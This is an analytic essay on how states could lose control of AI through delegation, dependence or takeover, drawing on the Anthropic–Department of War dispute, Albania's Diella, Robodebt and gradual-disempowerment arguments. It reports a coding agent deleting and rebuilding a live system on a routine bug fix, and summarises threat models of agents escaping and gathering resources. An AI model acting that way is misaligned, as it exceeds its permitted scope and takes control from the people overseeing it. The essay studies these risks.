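# Could control of advanced technology pass from people to machines, and what would that mean for the states that own it?

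## What it means to own, run and control an AI system

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence, run simulations and write software, often with systems built by private firms. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance ask whether people could lose control of such systems. For states, the question is whether they could have full legal ownership of an advanced technology while its outputs decide matters that ministers, courts and officers used to decide. This is difficult to discuss partly because everyday speech treats owning, running and controlling a thing as much the same, but owning an AI system often does not mean running or controlling it.

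### The parts of an AI system and who holds them

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, chips and power that run it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, its developer adjusts the weights over a huge body of data until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. A large language model learns patterns in text this way and produces text in reply to a request. Once it has tools, such as a browser or a command line, it can work through a task over many steps without new instructions at each one, and people then call it an AI agent.

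The weights do nothing by themselves. They need specialised chips, a data centre to house them, electricity, and staff who can retrain the model, repair the software around it and notice when something goes wrong. A different party can hold each of these.

Firms that train the leading commercial models generally keep the weights to themselves, although some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the US chip designer, promotes "AI factories", data centres filled with its own chips, as national infrastructure. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) observes that a growing share of what the most capable systems can do comes from computing at the moment of use, and that a small number of cloud providers worldwide carry out that computing. Whoever runs those data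 centres can watch the traffic and, in principle, stop it. This applies less to models that users run on local machines, where outsiders see much less.

Electricity is the part that states are most likely to hold already. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI firms often draw on state-owned grids. They cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will need around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than double the earlier demand. Knowledge of how a model works mostly stays with the developer's staff. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training method. Singh and Reuel count such secrecy among the things that keep states from overseeing the firms.

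### Owner, customer, regulator

A state can own an AI system, buy the use of one, or regulate a firm that owns one. Many do more than one of these at once.

Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia that, according to Yew and colleagues, outperforms leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. Canada's "Sovereign AI Compute Strategy" instead invests in domestic computing infrastructure, which keeps the machines within reach of Canadian law, though the state need not own them. A site and the models used there can also have different owners. The US federal government owns most of its National Laboratories, and Anthropic, a US developer, was the first leading AI firm to deploy its models there, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

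Other governments buy "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models from firms. The label refers to sovereignty, a state's supreme authority at home and independence from outside powers. Yew and colleagues worry that this lets the sellers define what sovereignty means. A government may get local data storage and a model in the national language but still rely on a foreign supplier for the chips and updates.

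A state that regulates a private owner of AI can order audits, require firms to keep data inside the country, restrict chip exports, bring antitrust cases or cut a firm off from the grid. Singh and Reuel contrast these powers with those of firms, which can move to a laxer jurisdiction, lobby, keep their models closed and develop faster than regulators can follow. Their framework sorts these mechanisms and illustrates each kind with a case study, but it does not measure which side is stronger. The balance surely differs between, say, the United States and a small country whose economy depends on a few foreign technology firms.

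### Ownership, authority and control

The owner of an AI system is the state or firm with legal title to it, or to parts it needs to run. Authority is the recognised right to decide a matter. A minister, for example, has authority over visas even if a junior official or a computer score determines the outcome of nearly every application.

Control is harder to define, and much of the writing on "loss of control" doesn't try to. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and offer a definition. They say that people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that a person or group desires. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come from luck, such as winning the lottery. The definition concerns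 what people can achieve, and commanding other things matters only as a means to that. They give the example of a farmer who has a fine harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry.

Here, an "entity" is whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or a nation. A "system" is the means of achieving them, which includes people and institutions as well as machines. In the Apollo programme, the United States was the entity that set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and the system for reaching it included up to 400,000 workers.

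Control in this sense has four requirements, illustrated here by a welfare agency that wants to pay every eligible claimant and nobody else.

The agency must be able to set its goals and change them. Goals form a hierarchy, from broad ideals through strategy to daily operations, and the lower ones will sometimes fail or go out of date. If parliament changes who is eligible and the agency cannot change the goals its staff and software work toward, it has lost an essential part of control, even if every payment still goes out on time.

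It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The agency has to learn who has claimed and who has been paid, decide what to do, act, and then check what changed as a result. Chin and colleagues take this loop from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback. They also use Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's (1970) theorem that a good regulator must have a good model of whatever it regulates. An agency that is badly wrong about its claimants will make bad decisions however diligent it is.

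The loop must also have enough capacity to respond to disturbances, a requirement Ashby called the law of requisite variety. A weak heating system cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard, and neither can a powerful one whose thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation, and only the second counts towards control. An agency may have a thousand trained inspectors, but they add nothing to its control if its rules forbid them to leave the office.

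Finally, the parts must work toward the same goals. A delivery company cannot direct its drivers minute by minute, so it uses rules and bonuses to bring their aims close enough to its own. The agency must likewise bring the aims of its contractors and software close enough to its own. A mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its owner intended is called misalignment.

Control in this sense comes in degrees, and a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies who is in control and at what level. For example, a ministry can lose control of one payment scheme while still controlling the budget. The definition also implies that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges can no longer do what they set out to do but nothing else has taken control.

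Someone who can disturb a system in ways that reliably bring about what they want seems to have control of it. Some social theorists deny that anyone can control a social system. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, hold that outsiders can disturb a political system or an economy but never command it, so control of either was always a fantasy. But without some such notion of control, we couldn't distinguish a government that can steer from one that can't.

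A more practical worry is that the definition is too broad. By this standard, Air Canada lost a little control when its chatbot issued discounts against company policy, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. For the question of machines and states, it is more helpful to use "loss of control" narrowly, to mean any outcome in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, however that came about.

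Even this narrower use covers everything from a brief disruption to a permanent change, so a scale is useful. Stix and colleagues (2025) proposed one with three grades: deviation, bounded loss and strict loss. Chin and colleagues report that it is based on two measures, severity and persistence. Deviation is the mildest grade, and strict loss is the most severe and longest lasting. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services responded to a routine bug-fix task by deleting and rebuilding a live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. That incident would rank low on both measures because staff restored the service and the harm didn't spread beyond it.

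### A state that owns what it cannot change or stop

Suppose a state has bought an AI system, including the model weights and the data centre, and uses it to decide tax assessments and welfare claims. The state's staff cannot retrain the model. They also cannot switch it off without payments stopping within days, because the offices that once did the work by hand have closed.

The state owns the system. It also keeps its authority, since parliament may still legislate on tax and any court would recognise its right to do so. But it does poorly on the four requirements. It can announce a new goal but cannot make the system pursue it. It may sense that assessments are going wrong, but it has no way to intervene. If the system's aims match its own, that is now a matter of luck, which does not count as control. This state has title and authority over tax and welfare without control, though it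 may be as much in charge of its army or its foreign policy as before.

Who has gained control depends on whether the vendor's engineers could retrain the model, which the description does not say. If they could, control has moved to a firm, a problem states have faced before. Yew and colleagues compare today's "sovereign AI" contracts to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave British and American companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East and control over territory that rivalled the host state's own. They concede that the parallel is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and AI firms come to sell one. Still, the concessions show that a recognised state can lack control over something inside its borders for decades with no machine involved. If nobody could retrain the model, including the vendor, the case is new.

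A state can physically switch off most AI systems, because it has police and, in many countries, owns the grid. This power distinguishes it from an ordinary customer. In the example, though, the state would have to stop all pensions in order to correct some of them. Such crude control does not meet the requirement of capacity.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

The most instructive real case so far concerns the limits that a private owner may place on a state customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work.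 Anthropic's usage policy let the department use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the US Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. If both sides meant what they said,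 the dispute was less about any planned operation than about who would make the final decision on how the department used Claude. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

Hegseth gave the firm until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the firm. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department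 of War*.

The two courts reached different results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and permanently blocked one designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the upheld designation rests on a statute with a wider definition of risk, which covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", not only by an adversary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

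Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. In the meantime, the second designation stands, and the department can keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts.

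The four requirements help show who controlled what. Anthropic owned the model and had a contractual right to limit its use. But it could not sense a breach, because it had no direct view of what the department did with Claude, and it could not intervene against one, because it had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The department could do both, but it lacked assurance about the model's own dispositions, which Anthropic had shaped in training.

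The appeals court based its ruling on that gap. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov once it was in place, but the judges found it enough that the firm had trained the model and might in theory supply updates. The evidence that training had ever hindered the department was thin. Part of it concerned refusals encountered by researchers at another agency. The California court, describing refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Even so, whoever trains a model determines some of its behaviour in advance, and a buyer who cannot retrain it takes on that behaviour with the model.

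No machine gained control during this dispute. People had chosen how to train the model and corrected its refusals, and the remaining argument was between a state and a firm before human judges. The case does give a rough idea of how much the department relied on Claude. While barring its contractors from using Anthropic, the department also required the firm to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pressed this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The department was dependent to a degree, since it wanted up to six months to change supplier, but it could still change.

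### Machine power and the routes to it

Machine power exists when an AI system's outputs determine what happens and no human institution could reverse them if it tried. Such institutions include parliaments, courts, army staffs and company boards.

Both halves of the criterion matter. If an official approves every recommendation a computer makes, the computer's outputs settle her decisions, but she and her superiors keep the power as long as any of them could overrule it. A computer worm that nobody can eradicate meets the other half of the criterion but may not settle anything important. Because of the words "if it tried", the criterion depends on what an institution is able to do rather than what it usually does. That ability is hard to observe, because an institution that has never attempted a reversal may not know whether it could carry one out.

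The criterion does not depend on what goes on inside the machine. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as having goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, without proof that it is conscious. Machine power does not require even goal-directed behaviour, since a system with no goals of its own could keep a state on an old policy simply because nobody can change it. Machine power also does not imply harm. A system that ran a country's finances well but could not be withdrawn would score low for severity and very high for persistence on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

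By this criterion, the first of the two hard cases, the Anthropic dispute, is not a case of machine power. In the second, a state cannot retrain or switch off its tax system. If the vendor's engineers can still change the model, that state is not under machine power, but if nobody can, it is, at least for tax and welfare. The criterion is difficult to apply mainly because of the word "could". At some point a reversal becomes so difficult that a state can no longer carry it out, and people will disagree about where that point is.

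Control could pass from a state to AI systems in three ways. In delegation, the state deliberately lets an AI system make certain decisions, and may or may not be able to withdraw that power. In dependence, the state cannot function without the system, even if it has the legal right to switch the system off. The thesis of gradual disempowerment describes a society-wide version of dependence, in which people lose influence step by step as machines replace them. In takeover, AI systems seize control against the will of the people who held it.

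The routes require different abilities from the technology. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, describe one threat in which an agent escapes its surroundings and gathers resources for itself. They judge that current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities this needs. Their other threat is an agent that an institution deploys legitimately and that goes beyond its intended limits, which requires only abilities that current systems already have. They caution that nobody has validated their frameworks against a confirmed real-world incident. Their interviews also suggest that there is no sharp line between delegation and dependence, because as agents prove useful, operators check the outputs less closely, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give away.

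## Decisions that governments hand to machines on purpose

Governments delegate decisions to machines openly, and usually for reasons they can defend. A ministry that lets software pick out suspicious tax returns gives up little control. It is harder to tell when sensible delegation of routine work becomes something ministers can no longer supervise or reverse, and whether any government has reached that point.

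### Why a state delegates

Governments commonly hand decisions to machines to save time and money. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, note that US federal agencies reported about 1,200 uses or possible uses of AI in 2022. Their examples of government uses include enforcing tax law and looking for fraud in claims on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Software can check every claim where inspectors could only check a sample, and each extra check costs almost nothing. Much of the saving comes from employing fewer people, which later makes it hard to stop using the software.

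Machines also appeal to governments because they look impartial. When Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI "minister" called Diella in September 2025, he promised faster government and public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption", according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports his later explanation that technology has no friends to favour and no reprisals to fear, which matters in a small country where so many people are related.

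Software can treat people unfairly even though it has no friends to favour. Unlike a corrupt official's favouritism, its bias can exist without anyone knowing about it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a widely used US health-risk algorithm that ranked patients by the expected cost of their care, as a proxy for how ill they were. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and this went largely unnoticed until outside researchers audited it in 2019.

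The last reason is fear of a rival. Srivastava and Bullock describe states racing to secure AI before their competitors do, and the pressure is sharper in military matters. If one country's defences respond to an attack in seconds while its rival's officers need ten minutes to confer, the rival may lose before they have finished. The rival therefore automates too, even if both countries would rather have kept people in charge. This argument is strong where speed decides the outcome, as in shooting down a missile that is about to hit a ship. It has little force for pensions or road contracts, where taking another week does not expose a state to defeat. Even in war, the argument is weaker for a state that can survive an attack and still respond, because it has less need to respond instantly.

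### Four degrees of delegation

Take a ministry that awards contracts for road repairs. It could use an AI system in four ways, each giving away more than the last:

1. The system advises. It ranks the bids, and an official reads them and chooses.
2. The system decides and a person signs. The official approves the top-ranked bid, normally without reading the others.
3. The system decides alone. It awards the contract and releases the money, and people look at the result only if someone complains.
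4. Nobody can take the decision back.

When a government hands a decision to a machine, irreversibility can mean that a single act cannot be undone, such as demolishing a bridge or launching a missile. It can also mean that a ministry can no longer take back the authority it gave the machine, perhaps because nobody left on its staff knows how to evaluate a bid. This can happen without full automation. If officials sign whatever the system recommends for fifteen years, they may lose the skill to decide for themselves, even though they still sign every contract.

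A machine can hold power only at the fourth degree, because at the other three a minister can still cancel an award or replace the system.

### When a signature is only nominal

Governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will approve every decision. The value of that promise depends on whether the person could realistically say no.

An official first needs enough time to review each case. If she must approve 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to check that the form is complete but not that the answer is right.

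The official also needs information that the system has not selected for her. Niu describes software that retrieves documents, ranks them and drafts a recommendation, and so determines what the official sees before she begins to judge. Approving a fluent draft takes little time, whereas reconstructing the file behind it may take all afternoon. Approving is therefore rational, and a conscientious official with a heavy workload will do it as readily as a lazy one.

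Finally, she needs the standing to refuse. An official who follows the system and turns out to be wrong can blame the system, but if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, she takes the blame herself and may also have slowed down her office. Niu illustrates the problem with a story from the Qin dynasty in China. The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse, then secretly prosecuted the courtiers who had said it was a deer. The emperor still had the right to decide, but afterwards nobody would tell him anything that the chancellor disliked. In a modern office the penalty is a reputation for being obstructive, which is often enough to keep people from objecting.

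Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which 80 students carried out tasks in a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer aid that watched the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to report an event that was visible on the gauges. Students with the aid responded correctly to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time.

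The American experiment tested students rather than civil servants, in a simulator where nothing serious depended on their answers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) later ran a set of experiments in the Netherlands that included more than a thousand civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The two results are compatible, because the Dutch experiments compared two kinds of adviser, while the American one compared having an adviser with having none. Together they suggest that people lean on advice whether it comes from a person or a machine. Governments still have reason to worry, because software can supply far more advice than any staff of experts, and every piece of it needs checking.

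A nominal signature is still useful because it identifies someone who is legally responsible. But as the Albanian case shows, that person may have had little ability to prevent the mistake.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. On 12 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced it as a member of his cabinet, with the task of cleaning up public tenders. But the president's decree, as printed by The Independent, charged Rama himself "with the responsibility for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) noted that Diella had no separate entry in the list of ministers, and that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person.

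Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella. The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the decrees had not made Diella a minister. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of Diella as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, to which the rules on who may hold office do not apply. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the judges added that responsibility for any action taken through an AI system stays with the public body or official with the legal power to take it.

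So if Diella ranked the bids for a road contract and the ranking was corrupt, the official with the power to award the contract would answer for that decision, and Rama would answer for the platform. The court also expects people to oversee such systems and to be able to suspend them if someone may have tampered with their data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

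These principles are less firmly established than the result. The majority did not examine the merits of the challenge because it found that the decrees contained no general rule to review. One judge agreed with the outcome but objected that the reasoning went beyond what the applicants had asked. Two others dissented because they thought that a minister must be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image.

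The responsible official, Rama or the courts could reverse a decision by Diella. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed to lend them to the portal's assistant but not to a minister, and she is claiming €1 million. The administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case proceed, Ta Nea reports.

Diella has most likely not made any decisions, which would explain why nobody appears to have reversed one. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. A year after its appointment, the head of the procurement agency still described the project as in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). On this evidence, Diella has hardly reached the first degree of delegation, despite its title.

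Diella was supposed to make tenders incorruptible, but prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed it with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that they have not been indicted and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still shows why the appearance of impartiality is a poor reason to delegate decisions to a machine. Anyone who wanted to fix a tender could bribe the people who maintain the software instead of the official who chooses the winner.

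### A vote on a Kazakh board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. The fund holds the state's stakes in the country's railway, oil and uranium companies. The fund says SKAI draws on its internal documents and earlier board decisions.

SKAI's advice may give it more power on the board than its vote does. Its vote settles a matter only when the human directors are almost evenly divided, and the government, as the fund's sole shareholder, can replace the board. SKAI's analysis could matter much more if the other directors read it before they vote and have no independent source. It would have that influence even without a vote.

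The arrangement also separates voting from liability. A human director who neglects his duties risks dismissal, a lawsuit and damage to his reputation, but none of these would harm SKAI. If it casts the deciding vote for a disastrous investment, the people who voted with it and whoever gave it the seat will have to answer for the loss. Judging whether the board has really delegated anything would require minutes showing how often the human directors voted against SKAI and whether any motion passed only because of its vote. The power to reverse is clear enough here, but the announcement contains no information about its use.

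### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software than either of these but did far more damage. From 2015 the government used automated data-matching to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If the person didn't reply or could no longer find old payslips, the department could raise a debt based on the average.

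For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, then lose her job and correctly report no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for six months. Entitlement depended on actual earnings in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove that anyone owed money.

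When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation, in addition to the repayment of the money collected and the cancellation of the remaining debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

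Many people could reverse these decisions, and some did. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and rulings at that level of the tribunal were not public. When one recipient, Madeleine Masterton, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt before the court could rule on the method. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended that November when the government conceded that her debt was invalid. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone the same month and promised refunds in May 2020.

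In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that income averaging would need a change in the law. The refunds could undo only part of the harm, and the commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Ministers kept control of Australian welfare during these years. They could have stopped the software on any day and eventually did. But the scheme removed the routine check that a human investigator used to provide, and it put the burden of proof on people who often could not meet it. A minister could in principle have reversed a notice, but this made little difference to the person who received it.

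### The Chancellor Trap

Niu argues more broadly that cases like this are hard to notice because well-run digital administration keeps failures out of politics. The title refers to the ministers and secretaries who served Chinese emperors. An emperor held *auctoritas*, the right to decide, but could not read every report from a vast territory, so *potestas*, the working capacity to govern, drifted to the people who handled the documents. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, for instance, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs began as messengers and ended up choosing which reports the emperor saw first. Niu expects power to drift in the same way, without being seized, to AI systems that sort files, draft decisions and score performance.

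Niu next describes a "legibility threshold". Parliaments and newspapers seldom inspect an agency themselves and instead rely on complaints to alert them to problems. If software absorbs the complaints, smooths over the disputes and sends everyone a plausible reply, fewer complaints reach them. An agency that conceals its failures then looks the same from outside as one that has none.

Niu assembled annual data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. He measured visible failure with the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents from press reports and other public sources. He measured digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores the range and sophistication of a government's online services from 0 to 1. The statistical models compare each country with itself over time, allow for a trend common to all ten, and relate each year's incidents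 to the previous year's index.

When a country's index rose by 0.1, the chance that the database recorded any AI incident there the next year fell by about ten percentage points (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). This result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It is significant in a second model, but that model excludes four of the ten countries because they had an incident every year or never had one, which leaves only 48 observations. The index had almost no relation to the number of incidents per head. Niu concludes that digitisation has more effect on whether any failures become visible than on how many there are once some do.

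That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Niu says the model of incidents per head covers only years in which an incident was reported, but it uses all 80 observations, and some of those must be from years with no reported incident. The model therefore doesn't cleanly separate how visible incidents are from how often they happen. The outcome also includes any AI incident in a country, even at private companies, and it is unclear why better online government services would keep a carmaker's accident out of the newspapers. With so few countries, a change in press coverage or in the habits of the database's editors could produce much the same pattern.

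Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish hidden failures from prevented ones, which is the largest limitation. Countries with better digital services may simply make fewer mistakes. Hiding failures is also different from losing control. An agency that finds its errors and corrects them without publicity may be bad for democracy, but it senses, decides and intervenes as well as any agency could. Another agency's failures may be in the news every week because nobody there can fix the software. Counts of public incidents are therefore a poor measure of lost control.

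Robodebt, one of Niu's main examples, only partly fits the argument. Niu writes that the system shielded the cabinet from its effects until the scale of the injustice forced a royal commission. The unpublished tribunal rulings support this, but the scheme ended more than two years before the commission began work. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a critical report that April. People had the information they needed to stop the scheme, but ministers chose to continue it until a lawsuit forced the government to act.

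### A decision that two states say they will keep

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments have refused to delegate decisions to machines. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House summary, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. Governments have reason to be cautious because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas a mistaken welfare debt can be refunded.

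In 2026 the summit statement has political weight but no legal force. It has no treaty or inspection regime behind it and no agreed definition of human control, and Biden left office two months after making it. The American commitment has a firmer basis in domestic policy. The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2024 says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping its word, though each has its own strong interest in not letting software start a nuclear war.

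The wording also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI for early warning, intelligence and drawing up options for a strike. A president who had a few minutes to respond to a warning that software had filtered, using a list of options that software had ranked, would be in much the same position as the official with 90 seconds per case.

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. A rule that a human must approve a launch does not guarantee that the next officer will have a reason to doubt the machine or a second source to check it against.

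Both countries can risk this refusal partly because they have submarines. A state whose missiles would survive a first strike can wait, check the warning and respond hours later, so a rival gains much less from having faster machines. A state that keeps all its missiles in silos whose locations its enemies know is more tempted to automate. No such state was a party to the statement in Lima.

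## Losing control through dependence: the argument from replaced human labour

A state can also lose control without deciding to give any of it away. When the tax office in the earlier example closed the rooms where clerks had worked out assessments by hand, the state came to depend on its software and stopped needing the clerks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if human labour stopped being needed across a whole society, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tried to take it from them.

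### The argument in five premises

The argument reduces to five premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, consent and military service.
2. AI systems become a cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Institutions then need people less, and people lose control over them.
4. The economy, culture and the state push one another further in the same direction.
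5. Eventually people cannot reverse the change, because they would need the influence they have already lost.

If all five are true, people will permanently lose the ability to direct their societies, even if no person or machine intends it. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

The argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting for a party or by buying from one shop rather than another. They have implicit control when their labour is needed, because they can withhold it. A mine owner who cares nothing for miners still needs them alive, able to read safety notices and willing to work, so he has a reason to pay for a clinic even if no law requires one. If machines dig the coal, he loses that reason, even if his attitude towards miners stays the same.

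Explicit control can also weaken without anyone repealing a law. Consumers influence what firms make only if they have money to spend, and most people get their money from wages. Voters choose a parliament, but it governs through officials who have to understand its laws and carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may pursue bad incentives more effectively than people do, so that a firm that makes money by keeping people on their phones late at night would get better at doing so.

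### What a state needs from its people

Taxes are the easiest of these needs to measure. The US federal government collected $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion and payroll taxes $1,748 billion, together 84% of the total. Taxes on work made up somewhat less than that, because people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Corporate income taxes brought in only 9%.

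As a hypothetical example, suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 70 of them from taxes on work. If all workers earned the same and half of them went on strike for the year, the state would lose 35 units. If machines did most of the work and taxes on people's work raised only 15 of the 100 units, the same strike would cost the state 7.5. A loss of 35% of US federal revenue in fiscal 2025 would be about $1,830 billion, slightly more than that year's entire deficit, while a loss of 7.5% would be about $390 billion. A government might borrow the smaller sum and wait for the strikers to give up.

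Lost tax is only part of the pressure a strike puts on a state. A few thousand air traffic controllers pay a negligible share of a country's taxes, but they can close its airspace by striking. Their power depends on whether other people or machines could take over their work at short notice, which revenue figures don't measure.

A state also needs people to carry out its decisions. Officials can object to an unlawful instruction, leak it or resign, and ministers know this when they give one. Software that applies the same rule to a million cases does not resist unless someone has designed it to. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. If the law became so long and changed so fast that only machines could follow it, a citizen would need a machine to find out whether she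 had a case against a decision.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become permanent. In its scenario, set around 2049, institutions hand more decisions to software because human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. Officials who sign whatever a system recommends lose their skills, as already described, and that loss spreads until nobody is competent to contest the results. Citizens still vote and ministers still hold office, but neither has much effect. The scenario is a chain of plausible steps, not a finding about any existing government.

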